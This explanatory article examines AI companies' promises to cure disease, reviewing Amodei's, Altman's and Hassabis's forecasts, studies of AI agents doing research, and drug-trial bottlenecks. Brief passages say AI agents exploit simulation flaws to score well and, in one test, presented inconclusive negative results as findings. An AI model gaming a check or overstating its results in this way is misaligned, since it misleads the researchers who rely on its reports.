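# Superintelligence for science: what it would mean for AI companies to pursue cures and new physics

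## What do AI companies mean when they promise to cure disease with superintelligence?

Since 2024, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have predicted that their technology will cure most or all human diseases. The best-known predictions come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models.

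Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work, including scientific research. The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common. Nobody has built such a system. A program that beats every human only at chess, or only at predicting protein shapes, does not qualify.

To make an AI model, a lab passes a vast amount of data through a program and adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers are useful. This long computation is called the training run. Running the finished model is called inference. Answering a short question takes little inference, but working on a research problem for days can take a great deal. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute. Companies often give the size of their data centres in gigawatts of electricity, and one gigawatt is about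 the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The three men do not always mean superintelligence when they talk about cures. Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he loosely defines as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Amodei dislikes that term and prefers "powerful AI", which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies could run, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A single copy would resemble an outstanding human scientist, but millions of fast copies working together would plausibly meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

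### Which diseases, and what counts as a cure

Hassabis and Altman make the broadest promises, though Altman's is more tentative. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company whose mission is to "Solve All Disease", a phrase he repeated when the company raised $5 billion in late 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?*. Altman writes in *Three Observations* that people can now imagine a world in which "we cure all diseases".

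Amodei's forecasts vary by disease. He expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. He expects most cancer to be eliminated, with deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more, though some rare malignancies might persist. He also expects most genetic disease to disappear, partly through better embryo screening, and Alzheimer's to become preventable, though he warns that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. For heart disease, diabetes and autoimmune disease, he forecasts improved treatment. He thinks most mental illness can probably be cured, and that the human lifespan might double to about 150 years.

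Amodei says that he used no rigorous method to make the list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in the details. His figure for cancer, a 95% reduction in deaths, shows how loose the list is. He starts from the observation that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, deaths would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years, so reaching his figure would take more than speeding up the old trend. He does name candidates, such as highly selective drugs that stop a cancer early and treatments tailored to each tumour's genome.

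Some of these distinctions disappeared when Anthropic wrote for investors. In October 2026 the company published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said AI was "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". LBC reported in *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests in filing* that the examples were cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The word "potentially" hedges the claim, but the list includes Alzheimer's and heart disease among the diseases to be cured, whereas Amodei had forecast prevention for Alzheimer's and better treatment for heart disease. The difference matters greatly to people who already have Alzheimer's, because prevention would come too late for them.

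### By when

Amodei's central prediction is that AI will compress the progress human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years, counted from the arrival of powerful AI. In his 2024 essay, he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If it arrived in 2026, his whole list would come true between 2031 and 2036.

In August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that he believed it would "actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", as quoted in CBS News's *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*. A former biologist himself, he conceded that this would sound crazy to biologists. Five to ten years from then is again 2031 to 2036, so he has not moved the date. But the quoted sentence leaves out the starting condition, the arrival of powerful AI, and is consistent with his earlier essay only if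 powerful AI has arrived or is about to. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published between the two statements, said that it could be one to two years away or considerably further out. Each year of delay would push the cures back by a year. The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) and Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) both gave the timeline as a decade without this condition.

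Altman's dates are for when superintelligence might arrive. In 2024 he wrote that it was possible "in a few thousand days", as quoted in Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age*, a page of notes on Altman's essay of the same name. Three thousand days from then would end in late 2032. By June 2025 he thought humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*. He doesn't say in these passages how long a cure would take after that.

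Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, down from his earlier forecast of three to five, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal profile. His proposed test for AGI concerns physics rather than medicine. It asks whether an AI with only the knowledge available in 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. The mission to solve all disease has no target year. Anthropic also gives no year when it introduces its own science research, where it writes of increasing "the pace of scientific progress" and of tools that make researchers more efficient.

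### What the promises depend on

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery in biology at least tenfold, and the rest of his forecast depends on his argument for this speed-up. He thinks a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major discovery a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are methods for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. And since many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many able researchers could pursue them at the same time.

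Amodei insists that the gain comes from AI that does a biologist's whole job, including choosing and directing experiments. He stresses this because the usual objection, that AI can analyse data but cannot produce better data, applies to a tool that only does analysis.

Amodei limits his estimate to roughly a tenfold speedup because intelligence cannot make cells grow or animals age faster, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Clinical trials add further delay, though he attributes much of it to the need to measure the effects of drugs that barely work, and he thinks a treatment with a large effect could get through in about a year. His estimate therefore depends on AI making discoveries that are unusually good as well as numerous. In the same essay, he is less optimistic about particle physics. Physicists already have many theories and too little accelerator data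 to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Amodei's unit of measurement, a century of human progress, also may not be a fixed quantity. He invites readers to picture it by looking back at the twentieth century, but an OpenAI paper on AI and medicine describes biomedical research as steadily less productive. Scannell and colleagues named this pattern Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. If each new drug keeps costing more research money, the next hundred years without AI may bring less progress than the last hundred did, unless spending keeps climbing.

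Altman ties the promise to compute. "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer", he wrote in a September 2025 post excerpted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025). In the next sentence, he gives customised tutoring for every student on earth as another possible use of ten gigawatts. The passage includes no calculation linking that figure to a cure, and his use of it for two such different jobs suggests that he meant it as an illustration. Some reports of the post were less careful, with The Independent telling readers that AI "could be close to curing cancer".

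Ten gigawatts is a lot of power. Altman favours nuclear power, but the computer scientist Andrew Chien told Fortune (2025) that he knew of less than one gigawatt of it that could be added to the grid before 2030.

Isomorphic Labs, like any drug company, has to succeed in human trials. It uses specialised AI to simulate biological systems and design molecules, and as of October 2026 it had not yet put a drug into a clinical trial, according to CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI*. Anthropic's current work is also far from the "country of geniuses" in Amodei's essay. Its head of life sciences partnerships, Jonah Cool, cites the essay as an inspiration, but the partnerships he described in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) use AI agents to speed up analysis, annotation and coordination in laboratories run by people.

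### Three claims inside one promise

AI companies often make these statements while raising money. Altman's ten-gigawatt post accompanied Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* reported that he also called compute the key to revenue growth. Anthropic put its version in a share prospectus. In 2024, Amodei said that he and Anthropic had talked so little about AI's benefits partly to avoid sounding like propagandists. The statements may still be true, but the argument "AI will cure cancer, so fund our data centres" depends on three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

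The discovery claim is that AI will become able to make the discoveries behind cures, or behind new physics, with little or no human work. Amodei's argument about CRISPR and similar advances supports only this claim. The weak version is that AI will find the right molecule or mechanism, while the strong version is that patients will be cured by a given year, which also requires the experiments, trials and manufacturing to go well. Because the prediction in the August post is about what it will be "possible" to cure, Amodei could be right about the science in 2036 while most patients are still waiting for cures.

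The value claim is that such discoveries will be worth more than anything else the same AI could do. Altman comes closest to asserting it when he writes that faster scientific progress may surpass every other effect of AGI. In the ten-gigawatt post, he writes that if compute is scarce, society must choose between the cancer cure and the tutors. He doesn't say which is worth more; since nobody wants to choose, he concludes, "let's go build". However much is built, somebody will still have to decide what to run on it, and paying customers may decide differently from patients. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told CBS News that coding is Anthropic's best-proven use, followed by cybersecurity and then financial and legal research, and that the company has not yet worked out how to make curing disease lucrative.

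The scale claim is that the prospect of cures justifies building ever larger systems. In *Three Observations*, Altman holds that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If each extra unit of intelligence multiplies the cost by ten, three more units multiply it by a thousand. If each unit multiplied the model's value by only five, three units would multiply it by 125, and value would fall further behind cost with each step. Altman asserts that value instead grows super-exponentially with intelligence, faster than any fixed multiple per unit. Value must then eventually overtake cost, and he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

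The conclusion follows if the premise holds, but the essay includes no measurements to support the premise, and "at some point" may come after the investors' money has run out. The essay also refers to socioeconomic value, which includes benefits that nobody pays the lab for.

Cures may not be the main reason for building larger systems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. On that reading, cures are one possible use of the resulting system. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* notes that Anthropic also warned investors about new bioweapons and about AI that evolves beyond human understanding and control. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that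 Amodei, despite his hopes for medicine, has called on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. Anyone who uses cures to justify building larger systems also has to weigh these dangers.

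## How much scientific research can AI do today?

In a research project, someone chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs a test of it, runs the experiment, analyses the data and checks the conclusion. The discovery claim depends on research automation, which means AI doing these steps with little or no human work. Today AI can do much of the design and analysis alone, once people have set up the task. It can propose hypotheses and spot leads in data, usually within a field that people have picked. It can direct robots to run some experiments, and people run the rest. There is least evidence that AI can choose a question worth asking or recognise when it has answered one properly.

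Most of the systems described here are agents. An agent is an AI model, such as Claude, running in a loop. It takes an action on a computer, like searching a database or running a program, then reads the result and picks its next action. An agent can work for days and hand parts of the job to other agents.

### Finding a lead

People usually supply the research question. Chan Zuckerberg Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* describes the Virtual Lab, a 2025 system in which a scientist poses a problem and an AI "principal investigator" assembles a team of specialised agents to plan the research. Real laboratories can then test the team's proposals.

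Agents had more freedom in the project behind Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company's biologists picked a family of enzymes, the reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and told the agents to search DNA databases for unusual examples. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed repeating DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The pattern was worth following up because biologists had first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat too.

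Anthropic's own write-up, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), explains why agents might be good at finding unusual sequences. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features that a programmer has listed in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody listed. A human expert can notice them but can't read billions of sequences.

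The agents produced a lead, but Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work, and most of the research remains to be done. The repeats are highly active when one of these viruses infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, but nobody yet knows what the system, which Anthropic calls ART, does. In remarks that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, said the find "merits further investigation".

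The discovery may not have been new, either. Mestre, a University of Copenhagen scientist, says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his group had studied the system for four years without publishing, and had shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic denies training its models on users' transcripts. The enzyme itself had already appeared in earlier studies, but Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

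If Mestre's account is right, Claude wasn't first, whether or not his group's findings ever reached the model. It is harder to settle whether Claude found the system unaided. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and picking out the repeats directly, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That is decent evidence that Claude noticed the pattern during the search. But a transcript can't rule out that something in the training data made this candidate stand out, and Anthropic holds that data. If Claude did work unaided, it took less than a day to reach a lead that specialists had thought worth four years of study, which would be impressive even if it wasn't first.

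### From a question to a finished study

A cleaner test would give AI a question that experts have answered but whose answer is not yet public. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran two such tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, though in AI research rather than biology. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data reaching a model no longer resemble its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computing credits for its experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

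They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

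The agents lacked judgement. Their first hypotheses were close to those the human authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small or hand-made datasets and gave them up after weak results. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They then presented negative results as findings, although their experiments were too small to show that an effect was absent. Every experiment ran on a computer, so slow laboratory work can't explain these failures.

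Some AI-written papers have done better. One of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. A paper by another system, Zochi, was accepted to the main proceedings of a leading language-research conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons to discount such successes. The first is that peer review at AI conferences is very inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The second is that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

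The test by Kirgis and colleagues also has weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had themselves already answered the questions in their own way. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on different agent software, so the problem probably isn't limited to one company's model. The researchers plan further runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which could do better.

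### Designing proteins to order

AI has done much better on narrower problems, where people set the goal and a laboratory can measure success. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes a test in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target in the body, so finding something that binds is an early step towards some drugs.

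Anthropic picked 16 targets and asked for 30 designs per target in each run. Opus 4.8 and the generally stronger Mythos Preview each worked on 14 targets at once in one 48-hour session, with $50,000 of cloud computing. Mythos Preview also worked on every target separately, in 24-hour sessions with $10,000 of computing each. Without human intervention in any design decision, Claude researched the targets, chose where the designs should bind, installed and ran publicly available protein-design programs, and ranked the results.

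People were more involved in the preparation. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words setting out what an expert knows about running such a project. About a third of it was scientific guidance. The rest covered things like pacing the budget and supervising sub-agents, and Anthropic revised these parts over trial runs until Claude could reliably keep working for a day or two.

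Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made Claude's proteins and measured whether they bound to their targets, without knowing which model had designed each one. One target clumped and gave no usable data. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 bound, and Claude succeeded on 14 of those targets. None of its 90 designs bound to the last one, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface. When the models handled all targets at once, the hit rate, or share of designs that bound, was 22.6% for Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's rate rose to 35.1% when it handled one target at a time. Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical today.

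Hit rates vary enormously between targets, so that general average is a rough basis for comparison. Adaptyv had run public design competitions on six of the same targets and measured the entries in the same laboratory, so those results are a better basis.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
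| Nipah virus G protein | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| GDF-8 (latent form) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

The gap is too large to put down to chance on the first four targets, but not on the last two. Adaptyv writes that Claude surpassed the hit rates of all its competitions, but for 15-PGDH each side had only one binder. The contest was also uneven, because entrants had different budgets and Claude's reading list included the reports or results of four of the competitions. The best competition entry against the Nipah protein still bound more tightly than anything Claude produced.

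Anthropic reported these results about its own product, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* pointed out that they had not had outside peer review. Anthropic chose the targets and combined the two laboratories' data to reach the final count of 354 binders. Adaptyv's measurements alone give 336, so combining the data made little difference. Anthropic has released its prompts, designs and measurements, so others can check the analysis or repeat the work. Adaptyv has a commercial interest in the results because it sells laboratory testing to people who design proteins with AI, but it had no way to favour one model's designs over another's.

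The study is good evidence that Claude can choose and run design software, work that normally takes a specialist days or weeks. It is weaker evidence of scientific originality, because other people had built the design programs and most of the targets were standard benchmarks, though Anthropic followed up in October 2026 with binders against scorpion neurotoxins. A binder also needs much more development before it can become a drug. The laboratories tested whether the proteins bound to their targets and, in some cases, to the animal versions of those targets, but not whether binding had any useful effect in a living cell.

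### Running experiments and reading the results

Software can now control some wet labs, which are laboratories for physical experiments on biological or chemical material. Adaptyv's lab accepts a protein sequence over the internet, and its robots assemble the matching DNA, use it to make the protein and measure how tightly the protein binds. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a GPT model to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, where the model designed biology experiments and revised them over successive rounds. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, by Singh, Lane and colleagues, describes a 2025 system that improves enzymes in an automated facility and is meant to need no human judgement.

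These laboratories automate particular kinds of experiment, and someone must first build the equipment and work out a reliable procedure. In the binder study, Claude never saw the laboratory results, so it couldn't learn from a failed first batch and design a better second one. Adaptyv names learning from results in this way as the next step.

Analysis is easier to hand over to AI because the data are already on a computer. In a test described in its August report, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for a chemical sample that a contract laboratory had already analysed, and asked it to determine which hydrogen atoms the compound contained and how pure it was. Claude worked on the data from two instruments at once, taking 23 minutes for one and 19 for the other. It put the purity at 96.4%; the laboratory had measured 96.33%. After a follow-up measurement, Claude first reported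 that four signals had vanished, then checked its work and corrected the number to two.

This was one routine sample. The laboratory took four days to produce its report, but most of that was waiting, since its records show about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two measurements. An AI that answers in 23 minutes would save a chemist days of delay but perhaps not much labour.

Even simple steps can fail without the right tools. In a post that Anthropic published, Laura Luebbert describes asking several agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve virus sequences from a standard public database. The strongest models were still not consistently accurate enough to build a dataset a researcher could rely on. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when her team gave them a conventional program that fetches the data the same way every time. An error at this stage is dangerous because it can make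 the results wrong even if all the later analysis is done correctly.

### Why cheap checking matters so much

Automation has gone furthest where results are quick and cheap to test. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Over 300 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once. Testing all 300 costs $3 if a computer can check each one for a cent, but $300,000 if each needs a $1,000 laboratory test. The same unreliable AI can therefore be very useful in the first case and nearly useless in the second. Cheap tests also let an agent catch its own mistakes as it works, and let developers train a model by rewarding answers that pass.

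Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, that as the cost of producing another hypothesis falls towards zero, physical testing becomes the step that limits the pace of research. Programs can already predict millions of new crystal structures, for example, but people still have to make a material to find out whether the prediction was right. Without more laboratory capacity, producing hypotheses faster only leaves more of them waiting to be tested. The researchers therefore expect faster progress in fields where a computer can check the results. Anthropic similarly says that most recent AI discoveries have come where checking is relatively fast, especially in mathematics.

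One way around the bottleneck would be to test ideas on existing data or in simulations. Tomašev and colleagues think both can weed out bad ideas but neither can replace experiments. Old medical records show which things occur together, but not which one causes the other. Simulations simplify reality, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well only because of a flaw in the simulation.

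In the binder study, Claude filtered its designs before any laboratory work by ranking them with programs that predict how two proteins fit together. The ranking helped, since 49% of its first-choice designs bound, against 27% overall. But it took laboratory tests to find out which targets Claude would do badly on, because the same kind of score could not have separated them from the others. When Shanehsazzadeh rescored the designs afterwards, the median scores for the three worst targets ranged from 0.68 to 0.70, while two targets where Claude did reasonably well scored 0.72.

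A better AI can still reduce the number of expensive tests needed. At Claude's overall hit rate, a laboratory has to test about four designs to find one binder, compared with seven to ten at the typical rate of 10 to 15%. Tests can also become cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and Adaptyv estimates that a design project that once took a whole laboratory a year now takes a few weeks and a couple of thousand dollars. If robotic laboratories make other kinds of experiment similarly fast and cheap, more of biology will become as easy to automate as protein design.

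Being able to run experiments easily is not enough if success is hard to judge. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could run experiments at will, but no program can measure the quality of research the way an instrument measures binding. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. A reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad would be valuable for training because it would let a model practise judgement. Neither the agents' own reviewer nor the human experts accepted either paper, though, so the experiment can't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good one.

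## How fast could an AI discovery become a cure?

Finding a promising molecule is usually the cheaper part of making a drug. A protein that sticks to its target in a laboratory test, like the binders Claude designed, still has to work in living cells, then in animals and then in people, and most candidates fail. This process usually takes 10 to 12 years, according to NDTV. Amodei's timeline for curing most disease, five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, therefore depends on how much AI can shorten it.

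### From target to approval

Drug developers start by choosing a target, usually a protein they think drives the disease. They look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then improve it until it is potent, stable and practical to make. Before testing the candidate in humans, they check its safety in cells and animals, which is called preclinical work. Human trials then run in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, typically in a few dozen people. Phase II looks for signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence.

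In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drugmaker Eli Lilly published a model of drug development that gave a typical length, cost and success rate for each stage. Costs have risen since then, but the proportions are still a useful guide.

| Stage | Time | Cost per project | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | $13.5 million | 51% |
| Preclinical | 1 year | $5 million | 69% |
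| Phase I | 1.5 years | $15 million | 54% |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | $40 million | 34% |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | $150 million | 70% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 years | $40 million | 91% |

On these figures, of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 54 reach Phase II, 18 reach Phase III and about 12 reach the market. Recent estimates are slightly lower. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project that campaigns for faster trials, puts the overall success rate at about 10% and the Phase III success rate at 57.8%.

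Of the stages in the table, AI has changed the first most. Bristol Myers Squibb, a large US drugmaker, now screens all of its small-molecule candidates with AI before they reach a wet lab, its chief executive, Chris Boerner, said at an Anthropic event covered by MedCity News. In the later stages, AI mostly helps with work that supports the experiment. Teslo lists drafting regulatory submissions, choosing hospitals to run a trial and matching patients to it.

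AI has done least about the most common reason drugs fail in Phase II, which is that they act on the wrong target, so they work as designed but patients don't get better. The Timmerman Report, a biotechnology publication, argues that AI needs plenty of relevant observations, a precise goal, and quick, trustworthy feedback. Predicting protein shapes met all of these conditions, helped by decades of laboratory measurements, but predicting whether blocking a given protein will help a person with Alzheimer's meets almost none of them. Jack Scannell, who named Eroom's law, argues in Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that training AI on data from poor laboratory models of a disease only produces wrong answers faster.

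### Twelve years or seven

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, sorts the delays in drug development into three kinds. Information latency is the time scientists spend finding and understanding what people already know. Operational latency is the time it takes to organise experiments and trials and to get a large company to act. Biological latency is the time that cells, animals and patients take to respond. He said that AI could cut information latency almost to zero and significantly reduce operational latency, but that "the biological latency we're stuck with". He estimated that biological latency accounts for about 60% of a 12-year timeline.

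If AI eliminated the 40% of the 12 years that it can shorten, a drug would still take 7.2 years, so the whole process would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Narasimhan's forecast of seven or eight years therefore assumes that AI removes nearly all the time it can. It is also unclear when his 12 years begin. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* counts them from a finished drug candidate, which would leave out the years spent finding the molecule.

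Narasimhan also thinks AI could double the industry's success rate, from about 8% to 16%. Out of 1,000 candidates, that would mean 160 approved drugs instead of 80, and each approved drug would have to pay for about five failures instead of eleven or twelve. Shortening development from 12 years to seven would get each drug to patients sooner, but if companies kept starting 1,000 candidates a year at the old success rate, they would still eventually win 80 approvals a year.

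According to The Decoder, Narasimhan said that the big drugmakers have produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years, or about seven or eight a year. Doubling that average to about 15 would be an enormous gain for medicine, but Amodei's forecast assumes at least a tenfold increase in the rate of major discoveries.

Even doubling the success rate would be hard. Narasimhan expects much of the gain to come from better prediction of safety. According to Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*, Alex Devereson, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, attributes about a quarter of failures in mid-stage and late-stage trials to unintended effects in the body, which current AI models struggle to predict. In the Eli Lilly model, about 41 of every 100 drugs fail in Phase II or III, so a quarter of those failures is about ten drugs. Rescuing all ten would raise approvals from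 12 to at most 22, because some of the rescued drugs would prove safe but ineffective. AI would have to predict safety almost perfectly to double the success rate this way alone.

### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei thinks the biological stage could be shorter, because he blames weak drugs for much of its length. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. He hopes a strong drug could get through this stage in about a year. He also expects AI to build better animal models, cell models and perhaps simulations, so that researchers need fewer rounds of testing in people.

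The statistics support his first point. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of patients that a trial needs in each group as

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal spread between patients. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the effect is a fifth of the normal spread, each group needs 400 patients. If it is four times as large, each group needs only 25, and a hospital can recruit 25 patients much faster than 400.

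The rule works less well when the outcome is a rare event. Suppose that 1% of untreated patients break a bone each year and that a new drug prevents every fracture. In a one-year trial with 600 people in each group, about six untreated people will have a fracture and no treated people will. If the drug did nothing, a split as lopsided as six to nil would happen only about 3% of the time, so the trial could be enough to show that the drug works. It would not show that the drug is safe, because a side effect that strikes one person in 1,000 would more likely than not be absent among the 600 treated people.

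Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months and could have approved in about two. That approval was an emergency authorisation, and full approval in the United States took until August 2021. The vaccines had a very large effect, and the virus was spreading so fast that cases built up within weeks, but the main trials still enrolled more than 30,000 people each. So a large effect can make a trial much shorter when the outcome appears quickly, but the trial may still have to be large.

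Teslo was replying to a later interview in which Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. She objects that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Her best evidence is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mainly in older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, whose bones respond to drugs much as women's do. Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed 83.7% of the time, but they enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough people to break bones. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

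The osteoporosis record is strong evidence against the idea that better disease models alone will speed up trials, but weaker evidence against Amodei's argument about large effects. The rat model identifies drugs that work, but a trial probably needs 10,000 people because the benefit is modest. A trial of a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need far fewer. Nobody knows whether AI can find drugs that strong for most diseases. If it only made moderately effective drugs easier to find reliably, trials would take about as long as they do now.

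Teslo also doubts that AI can build much better disease models without more human data. Most AI systems in drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which predict human responses imperfectly. The missing data come from small early trials, so AI can improve only as fast as those trials run. She favors copying Australia's system, in which most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that trial sites there start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States.

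### When the outcome takes decades

Ageing is the hardest case for a five-to-ten-year forecast. If a treatment stretched the human lifespan to 150 years, a 60-year-old who took it today would have to live another 90 years to prove it. Amodei concedes in a footnote that we might double the lifespan within his time frame without yet knowing it. Trials to prevent Alzheimer's face a milder version of the same problem, because researchers have to treat people who are still well and wait to see who declines.

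The usual way to avoid the wait is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. For example, bone density can stand in for fractures. AI could help find such measurements by searching data from many old trials. But researchers then have to persuade regulators that the measurement predicts the outcome, which took 12 years for bone density. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process, not on a lack of scientific ability.

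Several research groups have built ageing "clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from molecular measurements. Insilico Medicine (2026), an AI drug company, reports that its lung drug rentosertib consistently lowered biological age on six such clocks. But no long trial has yet shown that people live longer after a drug lowers their clock reading. A superintelligent AI might design a better clock in a week, but researchers would still need to check it against how long people actually live.

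Slow outcomes also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators accepted a short-term surrogate endpoint in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours. The study estimated that reaching the market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes good drug candidates plentiful while trials stay slow, companies will probably first test those for diseases where trials give results quickly.

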